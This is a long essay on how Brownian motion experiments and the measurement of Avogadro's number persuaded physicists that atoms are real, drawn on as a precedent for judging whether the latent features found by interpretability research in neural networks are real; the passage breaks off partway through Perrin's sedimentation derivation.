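# Brownian Motion and the Reality of Atoms as a Precedent for Latent Features in Neural Networks

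## Atoms in 1900 and features in neural networks today

Brownian motion is the endless irregular movement of microscopic particles suspended in a fluid. The botanist Robert Brown described it in 1827, and for most of a century it had no agreed explanation. In 1905 Albert Einstein calculated how far such particles should wander if invisible molecules were colliding with them. From 1908 the French physicist Jean Perrin measured suspended grains under a microscope and used the measurements to calculate how many molecules a given amount of matter contains. By 1913 most of the scientists who had doubted atoms accepted them, though nobody had seen one.

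Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks (the programs behind modern AI) compute their outputs, has a similar problem today. Its researchers explain a network in terms of "features", roughly the variables that it represents and uses, and "circuits", the connections through which features act on one another. Researchers have to infer features because they can't read them directly off a network. The history of atoms is a well-documented case of a sceptical profession coming to accept inferred entities, so it suggests one standard for claims about features, though people can reasonably dispute whether it is the right one.

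### What chemistry could not fix

John Dalton proposed in 1808 that each element consists of identical atoms that no chemical reaction can divide. If molecules contain whole numbers of atoms, this explains why, when two elements form more than one compound, the weights of one that combine with a fixed weight of the other are in whole-number ratios. But the theory involved three unknowns for each compound, namely the proportions by weight in which elements combine, the number of atoms of each element in a molecule, and the relative weights of those atoms. *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers* (van Fraassen, 2008) points out that any two of these determine the third, but chemists could measure only the first. Water might contain one hydrogen atom for each oxygen atom, with oxygen eight times as heavy as hydrogen, or two, with oxygen sixteen times as heavy. Chemists needed a further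 hypothesis to choose between such formulas, and in 1811 Amedeo Avogadro proposed that equal volumes of gas at the same temperature and pressure contain equal numbers of molecules.

Chemists still knew only the ratios of atomic weights. In his Nobel lecture, *Discontinuous Structure of Matter*, Perrin (1926) pointed out that these ratios would stay the same if all atoms shrank together, a thousandfold, then a billionfold, and so on until matter was continuous. No chemical law would change, and two grams of hydrogen would still burn with sixteen of oxygen to give eighteen of water. Perrin thought that an atom that could always be too small for any experiment to detect would lose "its interest and its reality".

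Chemists in 1900 knew the ratios between atomic weights but not Avogadro's number, N, which is the number of molecules in a mole. A mole of a substance (Perrin's "gram-molecule") is the mass that, as a gas, fills the same volume as 32 grams of oxygen at the same temperature and pressure. Dividing 32 grams by N gives the weight of an oxygen molecule, and the ratios then give the weight of every atom. The modern value of N is 6.022 × 10^23, or 60.2 × 10^22 in the form Perrin used.

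The first serious estimates came from kinetic theory, the theory that heat and gas pressure are the motion of molecules. If pressure is the combined effect of molecules hitting a wall, then for one mole

pV = ⅓ N m ⟨s²⟩,

where p is the pressure, V the volume, m the mass of one molecule and ⟨s²⟩ the average of the squared speeds. The product Nm is just the weight of the mole, so the equation gives the speed: about 460 metres per second for oxygen at freezing point. It does not give N. Double N, halve m, and nothing measurable changes, which is the shrinking problem again.

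The viscosity of gases made it possible to estimate both Avogadro's number, N, and the diameter of molecules. James Clerk Maxwell used a gas's viscosity to derive the average distance a molecule travels between collisions. Rudolf Clausius saw that this distance depends on how large a target the molecules present, and so on N times the square of their diameter. The volume of the same substance in solid form gives, roughly, N times the cube of the diameter, which provides the second equation needed to solve for both unknowns. By Perrin's account, the diameters came out between 2 and 5 ten-millionths of a millimetre, and N between 40 × 10^22 and 120 × 10^22.

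The modern value lies inside that range, but the range spans a factor of three, and the calculation assumed that molecules are elastic spheres. Perrin admired the reasoning but thought both its basic hypotheses and its approximations were too uncertain for it to be convincing.

### The case against atoms

The best-known opponents of atoms around 1900 had different objections. Wilhelm Ostwald, a chemist at Leipzig, wanted to build physical science on energy instead of matter, a programme called energetics. Ernst Mach, a physicist and philosopher in Vienna, accepted atoms as a mental aid for ordering observations but denied that their usefulness made them real. Pierre Duhem, a physicist in Bordeaux, held that a physical theory should classify experimental laws, not explain them by a hidden reality. The microscope had already made one previously inaccessible domain visible, and Perrin later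 said that he could hardly understand people who saw no point in asking about such domains.

The historian Stephen Brush argued in 1976 that critics of atomic theory were reacting against materialistic science in general, and that the theory's technical troubles mattered less. On van Fraassen's reading, the critics wanted a way to connect the theory's hidden quantities to measurements. The rival programmes also relied on energies and forces that were no more visible than atoms, and the energeticists had to add new kinds of energy to cope with particular cases. The chemist Jean-Baptiste Dumas, for example, had a technical reason for saying in 1836 that he would like to erase the word "atom" from science. He had tried to determine atomic weights from the densities of mercury and sulphur vapour, and the results did not agree with Avogadro's hypothesis.

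Each reading is probably right about some physicists. Brush's description fits Mach and Duhem well enough, but it does not fit Maxwell at all, because he had built much of kinetic theory himself and thought one of its failures might be fatal.

Kinetic theory failed to explain how much heat it takes to warm a gas by one degree. A gas that is free to expand needs more heat than a gas at fixed volume, because it does work as it expands. In kinetic theory, energy spreads equally over all the independent ways a molecule can move. If there are n of these, the ratio of the two heats is (n + 2)/n. A smooth hard sphere can move in three directions, so n is 3 and the ratio is 5/3, or about 1.67. Experiments gave about 1.4. If the molecules also rotate about all three axes, n is 6 and the ratio is 1.33, which is too low, and vibrations lower it further. Maxwell concluded in 1860 that the discrepancy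 "overturns the whole hypothesis", and in 1875 he still called it the worst difficulty that the molecular theory had met. Ludwig Boltzmann had a model with n equal to 5, which gave the right ratio. But physicists had other reasons to believe that molecules vibrate, and nobody could explain why none of the energy went into the vibrations.

Quantum theory eventually explained the specific heats, but they were still a main topic in 1911, when Perrin presented his results at the first Solvay Conference. Physicists accepted atoms while the theory still contradicted measured values. Holding another field to the standard that atoms met therefore does not mean requiring all its predictions to be correct.

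### Three directions in a plane

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. An input, such as a sentence, enters as lists of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, and often applies a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The list of numbers a layer computes for an input is the layer's activation. The length of this list is the layer's width, m, and each position in it is, loosely, a neuron. An activation of two numbers is a point in a plane, and one of four thousand numbers is a point in a four-thousand-dimensional space.

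Sometimes a neuron stands for one thing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how early researchers found neurons in text-processing networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, where many neurons are "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains this by treating features as directions in activation space, which need not line up with neurons. A layer can then hold more features than it has dimensions if the directions overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition.

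Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Take a layer of width two and three features, say "is in French", "mentions a dog" and "contains a date". Give each a direction of length one, at 120 degrees to the other two:

- French: (1, 0)
- dog: (−0.5, 0.87)
- date: (−0.5, −0.87)

If a text mentions a dog, with strength 2, and has neither of the other properties, the activation is twice the dog direction, (−1, 1.73). We read a feature back by multiplying the activation by that feature's direction, position by position, and adding the results. This gives −1 for French, 2 for dog and −1 for date. ReLU turns the negative values into zeros, which leaves the exact strength of each feature. The same method works whenever only one of the three features is present, so three features fit into two dimensions.

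The recipe returns wrong values when features occur together. If French and dog both have strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and the recipe returns 0.5 for each, half the true value. If all three features are equally strong, their directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as for a text with none of them, so no method of reading the activation could tell the two cases apart. Superposition is therefore useful only when features are sparse (rarely present). If each of the three appears independently in one text in a hundred, two or more appear together in about three texts in ten thousand.

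The second neuron in this layer is positive for dogs, negative for dates and zero for French, so anyone who studied it alone would find it polysemantic. Superposition would lead us to expect polysemantic neurons, but they do not prove it. Shi and colleagues point out that two features at right angles, which do not overlap, also produce polysemantic neurons if they lie at 45 degrees to the neuron axes.

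### What is hidden when every number is known

The example started with the features, but researchers studying a trained network have to start with the activations. They can print every weight and activation to as many decimal places as they like, repeat any run exactly and change any number inside the network, so they are far better off than Perrin was. But they can't tell from the activations alone which features are present. The pair (−1, 1.73) is twice the dog direction, and it is also −1 of the first neuron plus 1.73 of the second. Infinitely many other sets of directions would also add up to it. Researchers still have to find out which set, if any, the rest of the network uses.

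Elhage and colleagues describe a freedom in networks like that of Perrin's shrinking atoms. If a layer's activation h passes to the next layer without a nonlinearity such as a ReLU, we can multiply h by an invertible matrix M and replace the weights W applied to it with WM⁻¹. Since WM⁻¹Mh = Wh, the network's outputs stay the same, although the individual numbers in the layer can be entirely different. The network's behaviour therefore doesn't determine the layer's coordinates, just as the laws of chemistry didn't determine the scale of atoms.

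The best-known tool for picking out directions is the sparse autoencoder, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes as a second, small network of two layers. The first layer turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. The second rebuilds the activation by adding up stored directions, one for each nonzero number. Training favours accurate rebuilding and few nonzero entries. In the plane above, a successful sparse autoencoder would have three entries and would find the French, dog and date directions without anyone naming them. Each entry is called a latent. Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers often prefer this word because "feature" already has several meanings. The word also avoids assuming that a given latent corresponds to a feature of the network, which is disputed.

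In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, 82% of the latents had no neuron whose activity correlated with theirs above 0.3. This shows that latents are different from neurons, but not that the network uses them. A dictionary of latents can also leave a lot out. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with a reconstruction from 16 million latents. The model then predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

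A circuit is a set of connected parts inside a network that is thought to carry out a particular computation. In the toy layer, it might consist of the dog direction, the weights that read it and an output that makes the word "bark" more likely. Researchers test such a proposal by intervention, changing an internal value and observing the output. If they subtract twice the dog direction from the activation for the text that only mentions a dog, with strength 2, the dog reading drops from 2 to 0. "Bark" should then become less likely, while the French and date readings stay at 0. If the text is also in French and each feature has strength 1, removing the dog direction also raises the French reading from 0.5 to 1, because the directions overlap. Nobody in 1900 could remove a chosen atom from a gas and observe the effect, so neural network researchers have an advantage here. However, Joshi,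 Mueller and colleagues (2026) caution in *Position* that a successful intervention shows only that changing this value changes the behaviour under the conditions tested. The researchers may not have found the one mechanism responsible, and the effect may not carry over to new inputs.

### What researchers mean by a feature

There is no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three. A feature could be any function of the input, but then "cat plus car" would count as much as "cat". It could be any property that humans understand, but a network that predicts the shapes of proteins might rely on a chemical structure that nobody understands yet. They used the third definition, that a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They acknowledged that this was slightly circular and did not want to commit to a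 definition yet.

The meaning of "feature" has since become even more varied. Joshi and colleagues find the word applied to single neurons, to directions, to the entries of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary and to the nodes of a circuit. They define a feature purely geometrically, as a subspace, and leave it to experiments to determine whether it means anything. They add that researchers in the neighbouring field of causal representation learning assume that true underlying factors generated the data, then ask whether anyone could recover them. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, complain of a more basic confusion, in which "feature" sometimes refers to the thing inside the network that carries information and sometimes to the property of the input that the information is about. "The Golden Gate Bridge feature" could mean either.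 Theorists of deep learning have yet another usage, which concerns how the gradients of a network's output change during training. According to an appendix to *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), the theorists' definition is exact but hard to interpret, while those of interpretability researchers generally lack precise mathematical form.

The history of atoms suggests that a field can work with a faulty picture of its central object. Perrin's calculations treated molecules as hard elastic balls, and van Fraassen notes that other research had already shown that picture to be inadequate. But physicists agreed on what they were counting. Avogadro's number, N, was the same quantity whether they measured it through gases or electrolysis. It is much less clear that two laboratories counting features would be counting the same things. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition,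 and if they are right, it may have no single correct number of features. They think different ways of dividing up a network may suit different purposes, much as biologists study cells for some purposes and whole organs for others.

### Particles and cells

Interpretability researchers have compared features with the unseen objects of older sciences. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write that the relevant variables in a network's computation are unseen entities that researchers must "posit and discover like subatomic particles in physics", and are generally not its neurons or weights. This is the right order of reasoning, in which researchers first observe behaviour and then propose hidden entities that would explain it. They do not commit to directions or sparse autoencoders as the form these entities take.

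*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, compares features to cells instead. Microscopes revealed cells, the building blocks of living things, and the Anthropic team hypothesises that features are the basic units of computation in a model. The team warns against taking the comparison too literally, because cells are well defined and its own notion of a feature "remains fuzzy". Cells and latents also differ in how they are observed. A person with no theory of cells can see them through a microscope, but a latent appears only after researchers have trained a second network to find sparse directions, so it cannot serve as independent evidence that the first network uses sparse directions.

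The history of atoms suggests that explanatory success would not settle whether features are real either. Perrin counted hundreds of thousands of structural formulae in organic chemistry as arguments for the atomic theory, but all of them would have held however small atoms were. Barez and colleagues report growing calls for interpretability claims that others can reproduce and could in principle refute. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale, from an activation merely carrying some information about a property to an account in terms of features correctly predicting the results of changes that nobody used in constructing it. Most of the examples that make features attractive fall between these two levels. The question is whether research on features has yet produced a quantity that could support their reality as N supported that of atoms, one that theory ties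 to measurement, that separate methods agree on, and that could have come out wrong.

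## Einstein's predictions and the tests that first disagreed with them

Physicists eventually obtained a quantity of this kind from Brownian motion, but progress was slow. In 1879 the cytologist Karl von Nägeli tested the molecular explanation with a calculation and concluded that it was false. Several later measurements also disagreed with kinetic theory, and each time physicists had to work out whether the theory, the experiment or the arithmetic was wrong.

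### Ruling out the other causes

In 1784 Jan Ingen-Housz saw powdered charcoal moving violently in a drop of alcohol and attributed the motion to evaporation, as Duplantier (2007) recounts in *Brownian Motion, "Diverse and Undulating"*. Brown first studied the movement in particles from pollen, but he later found it in powdered glass and in a fragment of the Sphinx, so it could not be a sign of life. Many lifeless causes remained possible, and in 1829 the French physiologist François Raspail published a list that included evaporation, electricity, the observer's hands and the "ordinary motions of great towns", as Coko (2024) describes in *Controlling the Unobservable*. For most of the century investigators tested such causes by removing or varying one at a time. For example, the botanist Adolphe Brongniart covered his samples with a thin film of mica to stop evaporation, and the grains moved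 as before.

This method was better at ruling out causes than at finding the right one. Brongniart concluded from his own tests that the cause lay inside the grains.

The French physicist Gouy tested Brownian motion comprehensively in the late 1880s. According to Haw (2002), in *Colloidal suspensions, Brownian motion, molecular reality*, Gouy showed convincingly that outside vibration, light, surface tension and temperature effects did not cause the movement. It was weaker for larger particles and in more viscous liquids, and it never stopped. Gouy thought that the heat motion of the liquid's molecules moved the particles. He also saw that this would be a problem for thermodynamics, because particles knocking a tiny paddle back and forth might turn a wheel forever, which the second law seemed to forbid. If Gouy was right, the second law held only on average, for large numbers of molecules.

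Ruling out other causes could not prove that molecules were responsible, because there might have been a cause nobody had thought to test. As late as 1898, some scientists still attributed the movement to temperature differences. But after the long process of elimination, a quantitative molecular theory would have few competitors. Renn (2005), in *Einstein's invention of Brownian motion*, considers this an important reason why physicists later accepted one so quickly.

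### Speeds that depend on the interval

Nägeli used kinetic theory to calculate the average speed of a liquid's molecules, and the laws of elastic collision to calculate the speed that a molecule would give a suspended particle. Because the particle is so much heavier, this speed is vanishingly small. In 1900 Felix Exner, who favoured the molecular explanation, measured the speeds of particles under a microscope. He found that small particles moved faster than large ones and that all of them moved faster when warm, as kinetic theory requires. But the molecular kinetic energy he calculated from these speeds was far too small.

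Nägeli calculated that molecules could hardly move a particle at all, whereas Exner's particles moved much more slowly than they should have if molecules were hitting them. In 1906 the Polish physicist Marian von Smoluchowski answered Nägeli's objection by pointing out that a visible displacement is the sum of a great many pushes, so no single push has to be strong enough to produce it.

The answer to Exner is that nobody had measured the particles' speed. In kinetic theory a suspended particle has the same average kinetic energy as a gas molecule at the same temperature, so

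½ m⟨v²⟩ = 3RT/2N,

where m is now the mass of the particle, v its speed, R the gas constant and T the absolute temperature. Einstein (1907), in *Theoretical Remarks on Brownian Motion*, applied this to some platinum particles that the Swedish chemist Theodor Svedberg had observed. They weighed about 2.5 × 10^-15 grams each, and the equation gives 8.6 centimetres per second. Svedberg had reported about 0.03, nearly 300 times less.

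A particle does move at about 8.6 centimetres per second, but it doesn't keep the same direction for long. The French physicist Paul Langevin later calculated that friction with the liquid uses up a particle's existing motion in roughly a hundred-millionth of a second, while new collisions send it in another direction. In that time it travels less than a nanometre, a distance hundreds of times shorter than the wavelength of visible light. An observer can see only the net result of an enormous number of these movements.

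In a random walk, the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of time. Suppose a walker tosses a coin before each step and goes one pace right for heads and one pace left for tails. After two steps, the four equally likely results are two paces right, back at the start (in two ways) and two paces left. The squared distances are 4, 0, 0 and 4, which average 2. The average squared distance is 100 after 100 steps and 400 after 400 steps, so the typical distance is about 10 paces after 100 steps and 20 after 400. An observer who divides distance by time therefore calculates half the speed when watching for four times as long.

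Einstein noted at the end of his paper that the apparent speed keeps rising as the measurement interval shrinks, until the interval is about as short as the friction time. An observer with particular equipment will always mistake some average for the instantaneous speed, and that average is not an objective property of the motion. Experimenters had been somewhat puzzled that the speeds they measured rose, apparently without limit, as they shortened the interval.

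Exner had compared kinetic theory with a number that depended partly on how he made his observations, so the discrepancy was not evidence against the theory, and a better microscope would not have removed it. A count of a network's features would have a similar defect if it simply rose with the size of the dictionary researchers chose to train.

### From osmotic pressure to a distance

By 1905 Einstein had heard of Brownian motion but knew almost nothing about measurements of it. That May he wrote to his friend Conrad Habicht that if the molecular theory of heat was right, suspended bodies a thousandth of a millimetre across must move visibly, and that physiologists had apparently seen something like it. Boltzmann, the leading advocate of kinetic theory, had denied in print that the heat motion of a gas's molecules could visibly move suspended bodies. Einstein's formula was therefore a real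 prediction, in that nobody had adjusted it to fit known displacements.

The derivation begins with osmotic pressure, the pressure that dissolved molecules exert on a barrier that stops them but lets the liquid through. The chemist Jacobus van 't Hoff had found that in a dilute solution this pressure equals that of a gas with the same number of molecules in the same volume. With n molecules per unit volume, the pressure is nRT/N, which is how N enters the calculation. In kinetic theory a suspended grain is just a very large molecule, so Einstein reasoned that a suspension must have an osmotic pressure too, although in classical thermodynamics it had none.

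Now imagine a constant force F that pushes every grain to the right. The grains crowd together on the right until the osmotic pressure, which is higher where there are more of them, balances the push. For each unit of volume the balance is

nF = (RT/N) dn/dx,

where dn/dx is the rate at which the crowding increases from left to right.

The same equilibrium looks different if we count the grains going past. By Stokes's law, a force F drives a sphere of radius a through a liquid of viscosity η at a speed of F/(6πηa). The number of grains drifting rightwards across each unit of area per second is therefore nF/(6πηa). Diffusion carries grains back from the crowded side at a rate of D dn/dx, where D, the diffusion coefficient, measures how readily they spread out. The crowding stays constant, so the two flows must be equal:

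nF/(6πηa) = D dn/dx.

If we replace nF with its value from the first equation, dn/dx cancels and leaves

D = RT/(6πηaN).

The imaginary force does not appear in the resulting formula, which Straumann (2005), in *On Einstein's Doctoral Thesis*, counts as one of the beauties of the argument. William Sutherland found the same formula in Australia at almost the same time.

D describes how a crowd of grains spreads, and Einstein needed to know how far one grain travels. Physicists already had an equation for the spreading of a crowd,

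∂f/∂t = D ∂²f/∂x²,

where f is the concentration at position x and time t. Einstein kept the equation but measured each grain's position from that grain's own starting point. The function f then gives the probability that a grain has moved a distance x in time t. Multiplying both sides by x² and integrating over all distances shows that the average of x² grows at a constant rate of 2D. The mean squared displacement along one axis is therefore

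⟨x²⟩ = 2Dt = RTt/(3πηaN).

Einstein gave the example of a grain 1 micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) across, so its radius a is 0.5 micrometres, in water at 17 °C, or 290 kelvin. He took N as 6 × 10^23 from the kinetic theory of gases and the viscosity of water as 0.00135 pascal-seconds, in modern units. These values give a D of 0.32 square micrometres per second. The mean squared displacement after one second is twice that, 0.63 square micrometres, and its square root is 0.8 micrometres. Modern tables give a viscosity about a fifth lower, which would raise this distance to 0.9 micrometres. After a minute, the mean squared displacement is 60 times larger, but the typical distance is only about 6 micrometres. The grain's apparent speed is therefore 0.8 micrometres per second when measured over one second, but 0.1 when measured over a minute.

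It would have counted against the theory if the distance had grown in proportion to time, as it would if a current were carrying the grains. It would also have counted against the theory if grains of equal size but different materials had travelled different distances, because the grain's mass does not appear in the formula. With Einstein's other figures, the gas estimates of N (40 to 120 × 10^22) imply that a grain moves between 0.56 and 0.97 micrometres in a second. A reliable measurement of 2 micrometres would have implied an N below 10 × 10^22, too low to reconcile with the gas estimates.

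Einstein's formula for how far a suspended particle moves depends on Stokes's law holding for microscopic spheres and on the experimenter knowing their radius. A measured distance that disagreed with the prediction would have shown that something was wrong without showing what it was.

### The first measurements

Smoluchowski had worked on the problem independently since about 1900 and published his theory in 1906. He regretted the lack of direct experimental verification and tried to compensate by reviewing older observations. His formula had the same form as Einstein's but gave a mean squared displacement 64/27 (about 2.4) times as large, so anyone who wanted to test the molecular explanation in 1907 had two predictions to choose from.

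Langevin (1908), in *Sur la théorie du mouvement brownien*, settled the matter. He found that Smoluchowski's method, correctly applied, gave exactly Einstein's result. He then derived the result again by a route he called infinitely simpler. It starts with Newton's second law for a single grain along one axis:

m dv/dt = −6πηav + X.

The first term on the right is Stokes's friction, and X is the irregular force from molecular impacts. Langevin multiplied the equation by the grain's position x and averaged over many grains. The average of Xx is zero, because the impacts push a grain left as often as right wherever it is. In kinetic theory, the average of mv² along one axis is RT/N. This leaves an equation for the growth of ⟨x²⟩, and after about a hundred-millionth of a second the growth rate settles at RT/(3πηaN). The derivation does not use osmotic pressure, so a physicist who distrusted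 Einstein's first step could still reach his formula.

The measurements were worse. Svedberg studied tiny metal particles with an ultramicroscope, which shows particles too small for an ordinary microscope as points of light. He thought of Brownian motion as a kind of oscillation. He made the liquid flow so that the particles traced wavy tracks, which he measured, and in 1906 he announced that his results agreed with Einstein's formula. Einstein replied tactfully in a 1907 paper. He was blunter in a letter, *To Jean Perrin* (1909), where he wrote that he had immediately seen the errors in Svedberg's observations and theory. He said he had corrected only the worst of them because he could not bring himself to spoil Svedberg's pleasure in the work.

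Langevin had three complaints about Svedberg's experiment. Svedberg had not measured the mean squared displacement, the quantity in the formula. The real diameter of his particles was uncertain. Stokes's law was also better established for larger grains, so Langevin asked for new measurements on grains that experimenters could measure accurately under a microscope.

It is hard to establish how far Svedberg's results were from Einstein's formula. Langevin gave the discrepancy as a ratio of about 1 to 4. Lemons and Gythiel (1997), in *Paul Langevin's 1908 paper "On the Theory of Brownian Motion"*, think this most naturally means that Svedberg's mean squared displacement was a quarter of the predicted value. But Langevin also wrote that Svedberg's results were closer to Smoluchowski's formula, which gives a larger value than Einstein's. The two statements can't both be right on that reading,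 so Lemons and Gythiel conclude that Langevin misstated the case in some way. A Wikipedia passage reproduced on The Science Bookstore's page for *Etudes cinematographique du mouvement brownien* reports that Svedberg's displacements were 4 to 6 times too large. That fits Langevin's remark about Smoluchowski, but a secondhand copy of Wikipedia is weak evidence. If Langevin's ratio referred to squared displacements, the displacements themselves were off by only a factor of two.

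The difference matters because N is inversely proportional to the square of the displacement. A displacement 4 times too large makes N 16 times too small, or less than 4 × 10^22, a tenth of the lowest estimate from gases. A physicist who trusted such a figure would have had to give up either Einstein's formula or the gas estimates. Einstein and Langevin had good grounds for distrusting it instead. They explained what was wrong with the experiment before anyone had produced a better one, and their explanation didn't depend on whether the result agreed with the theory. Einstein's criticism applied equally to the agreement that Svedberg had announced.

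In 1908 Victor Henri, a physical chemist and physiologist working in France, attached a film camera to a microscope and recorded latex particles frame by frame. He measured displacements directly, as Langevin had asked. They grew roughly with the square root of time, as Einstein had predicted, but according to Wikipedia they were three times the predicted size. Henri suspected that Stokes's law failed for such small particles.

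How the displacements grew with time narrows down what could have gone wrong. A steady current would have made the particles' distance grow in proportion to time, at least over longer intervals. An error in the particles' radius or the liquid's viscosity would have changed every displacement by the same factor, which is closer to what Henri found. The physicist Aimé Cotton suggested that the intense light needed for filming had affected the suspension. If the displacements really were three times too large, heating alone cannot explain the error. The mean squared displacement would have been nine times too large, and heating water from room temperature to its boiling point raises that quantity less than fivefold.

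In 1909 Perrin could only attribute the disagreement to unknown experimental problems, and Haw writes that the reasons are still unclear. Physicists therefore rejected Henri's coefficient because other measurements contradicted it, without having found a fault in his method. Rejecting one discordant result is reasonable when many good ones contradict it, but in the spring of 1908 there were none, and a fair-minded sceptic could have said that the best experiment so far had gone against Einstein.

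The first results to agree with Einstein's formula came later that year from Chaudesaigues, who worked in Perrin's laboratory. According to The Science Bookstore, his experiments, together with Perrin's in 1909, finally confirmed the formula. Perrin's group used grains of known and nearly uniform size, as Langevin had recommended. If Stokes's law had been at fault, as Henri suspected, better grains would not have removed the discrepancy.

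### Bancelin, Hopf and a wrong derivative

Einstein had a second way of finding N, and here the mistake was his own. His doctoral thesis, which he completed in April 1905, used sugar dissolved in water. Sugar makes water more viscous. Einstein treated the dissolved molecules as small hard spheres and calculated that they should raise the viscosity from η₀ to

η = η₀(1 + φ),

where φ is the fraction of the volume that the spheres occupy. A measured viscosity gives φ, which depends on the number of molecules times the cube of their radius, or Na³. The formula for D gives Na from the rate at which sugar diffuses. The two measurements together fix both N and a.

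According to the editors' note *Dissertation on Molecular Dimensions* in the *Collected Papers of Albert Einstein*, the dissertation's results agreed poorly with those of other methods. They still differed after Einstein recalculated them with newer data, which raised N to about 4 × 10^23. He does not seem to have settled on which value to trust. He used a figure from gas theory in his 1905 paper on Brownian motion, his own figure in his 1907 reply to Svedberg, and something close to the gas figure again in 1908.

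By 1909 Perrin's measurements gave N as about 70 × 10^22, far above the thesis value. Einstein suggested that Perrin try the viscosity method on his own suspensions, and Perrin gave the job to a student, Jacques Bancelin. Bancelin used emulsions of mastic, a tree resin, with grains of several sizes. He confirmed that the increase in viscosity depended on the total volume of the grains and not on their size, as Einstein's formula implied. But the formula predicted that an emulsion containing 1% resin by volume would be 1% more viscous than the pure liquid, and Bancelin measured an increase of nearly 4%.

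Einstein first thought he had miscalculated. In a letter, *To Jakob Laub* (1910), he reported that even the most careful checking had found no error, and the margins of his own copy of the paper still show marks from a failed search. In another letter, *To Ludwig Hopf* (1910), he told his former student about Bancelin's result and asked him to recheck the work. Einstein could see only two possibilities, that the paper contained an error or that the resin took up more volume when suspended than Perrin believed.

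Hopf found the error within about two weeks. Einstein had differentiated the expressions for the liquid's velocity incorrectly when he calculated the pressures around a sphere. The physical reasoning was sound, but the formula should have been

η = η₀(1 + 2.5φ).

In *To Jean Perrin* (1911), Einstein wrote that the discrepancy was now smaller and that the theory was "practically certain" to contain no further errors. He was right, although his earlier checking had also persuaded him that the theory had no errors. In the published *Correction to My Paper* (1911), he credited both Bancelin's report and Hopf's check.

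The corrected coefficient changes N in a way that we can work out from the two relations. For a given measured viscosity, multiplying the coefficient by 2.5 makes the molecules' total volume, and so Na³, 2.5 times smaller. Diffusion still fixes Na. Dividing one by the other makes a² smaller by a factor of 2.5, so a falls by the square root of 2.5, about 1.58, and N rises by the same factor. The values of N, in units of 10^23, are:

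| Sugar data | Coefficient 1 | Coefficient 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Used in the 1905 thesis | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Newer data, from 1906 | 4.1 | 6.56 |

Einstein's first value for Avogadro's number was just over a third of the modern 6.02 × 10²³, because inaccurate data and an error in a derivative both lowered it. If he had corrected the derivative in 1905, he would still have got only 3.3 × 10²³, and he might well have looked for a fault in the physics.

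Theory and experiment still did not match perfectly after the correction. Bancelin published a coefficient of 2.9, down from his earlier figure of about 3.8, so the measured and predicted values had moved towards each other. A sceptic could fairly ask how hard Bancelin would have looked for the remaining error if Hopf's answer had been 3.8.

The sugar data provide better evidence for the correction because they did not involve Bancelin's resin. Hopf corrected a derivative because of a discrepancy in resin emulsions, and the same correction, with no further adjustment, brought a figure from sugar water into the range of the other estimates of N. We would have no reason to expect this from a coefficient chosen only to fit Bancelin's results. The closeness of the agreement still needs careful interpretation, because using Bancelin's 2.9 instead of 2.5 in the sugar calculation gives an N of about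 7.1 × 10^23. This is almost exactly the value Perrin had measured by 1909, but it is further from the true value than the result obtained with 2.5.

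## Perrin's measurements on resin grains

Perrin first obtained his value of N, about 70 × 10^22, by letting resin grains settle in water and counting how many remained at each height, without measuring their movement. He published the first results in May 1908. Einstein and Smoluchowski had already worked out that suspended grains should thin out with height as air does, but Perrin learned this only afterwards. As far as he could tell, neither had thought of using the effect to decide whether molecules exist.

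*Evident atoms* (Bigg, 2008) argues that Perrin's work was its own research programme, not only a test of Einstein's theory. In a 1903 textbook, Perrin agreed with the opponents of atoms that sensation is the only reality, provided that possible sensations count as well as actual ones. He pointed out that biologists could have developed the germ theory of disease without a microscope, and microbes would still have been things that somebody might one day see. To make the same case for atoms, he needed visible objects that obeyed the same laws as molecules.

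### A grain as a very large molecule

Gas molecules at a given temperature all have the same mean energy of motion, 3RT/2N, and van 't Hoff's work extends this to dissolved molecules. Perrin noted that this held even for quinine sulphate, whose molecule contains more than 100 atoms, and he saw no sign of a mass above which it would fail. A speck of dust is only a larger collection of molecules, so perhaps it has the same mean energy too, as Einstein had assumed.

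The experiment rests on this bridging assumption, which lets a measurement on visible grains fix a property of invisible molecules. Perrin (1910), in *Brownian Movement and Molecular Reality*, admitted that it "cannot be averred without hesitation", but thought it plausible enough to be worth testing. He had good reason to hesitate, because the assumption is a special case of the theorem that energy spreads equally over independent ways of moving, which had given the wrong specific heats for gases. Perrin (1909), in *Mouvement brownien et réalité moléculaire*, the French original of that work, remarked that hypotheses slip into the theorem's proofs and that no proof removes the need for experiment.

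Perrin also wrote that if the grains' energies had differed greatly from the value predicted by kinetic theory, and especially if they had varied from one kind of grain to another, the theory would have lost credibility and Brownian motion would still have needed an explanation. He wrote this after doing the experiments, but anyone could have drawn the same conclusion from the theory beforehand.

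The law for the heights comes from balancing two forces on a thin horizontal slice of the liquid. Let the slice have unit area and thickness dh, and let it contain n grains per unit volume. Each grain has radius a and is denser than the liquid by ρ, so its weight less its buoyancy is (4/3)πa³ρg, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The grains are more crowded below the slice than above it, so the osmotic pressure is higher below and pushes the slice up. On Perrin's assumption this pressure is nRT/N, as for a gas. The slice stays where it is if the difference in pressure supports the weight of its grains:

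−(RT/N) dn = (4/3)πa³ρg n dh.

If we divide both sides by n, we see that each equal step upwards removes the same fraction of the grains. Adding up the steps between a level with n₀ grains per unit volume and a level with n, a distance h above it, gives

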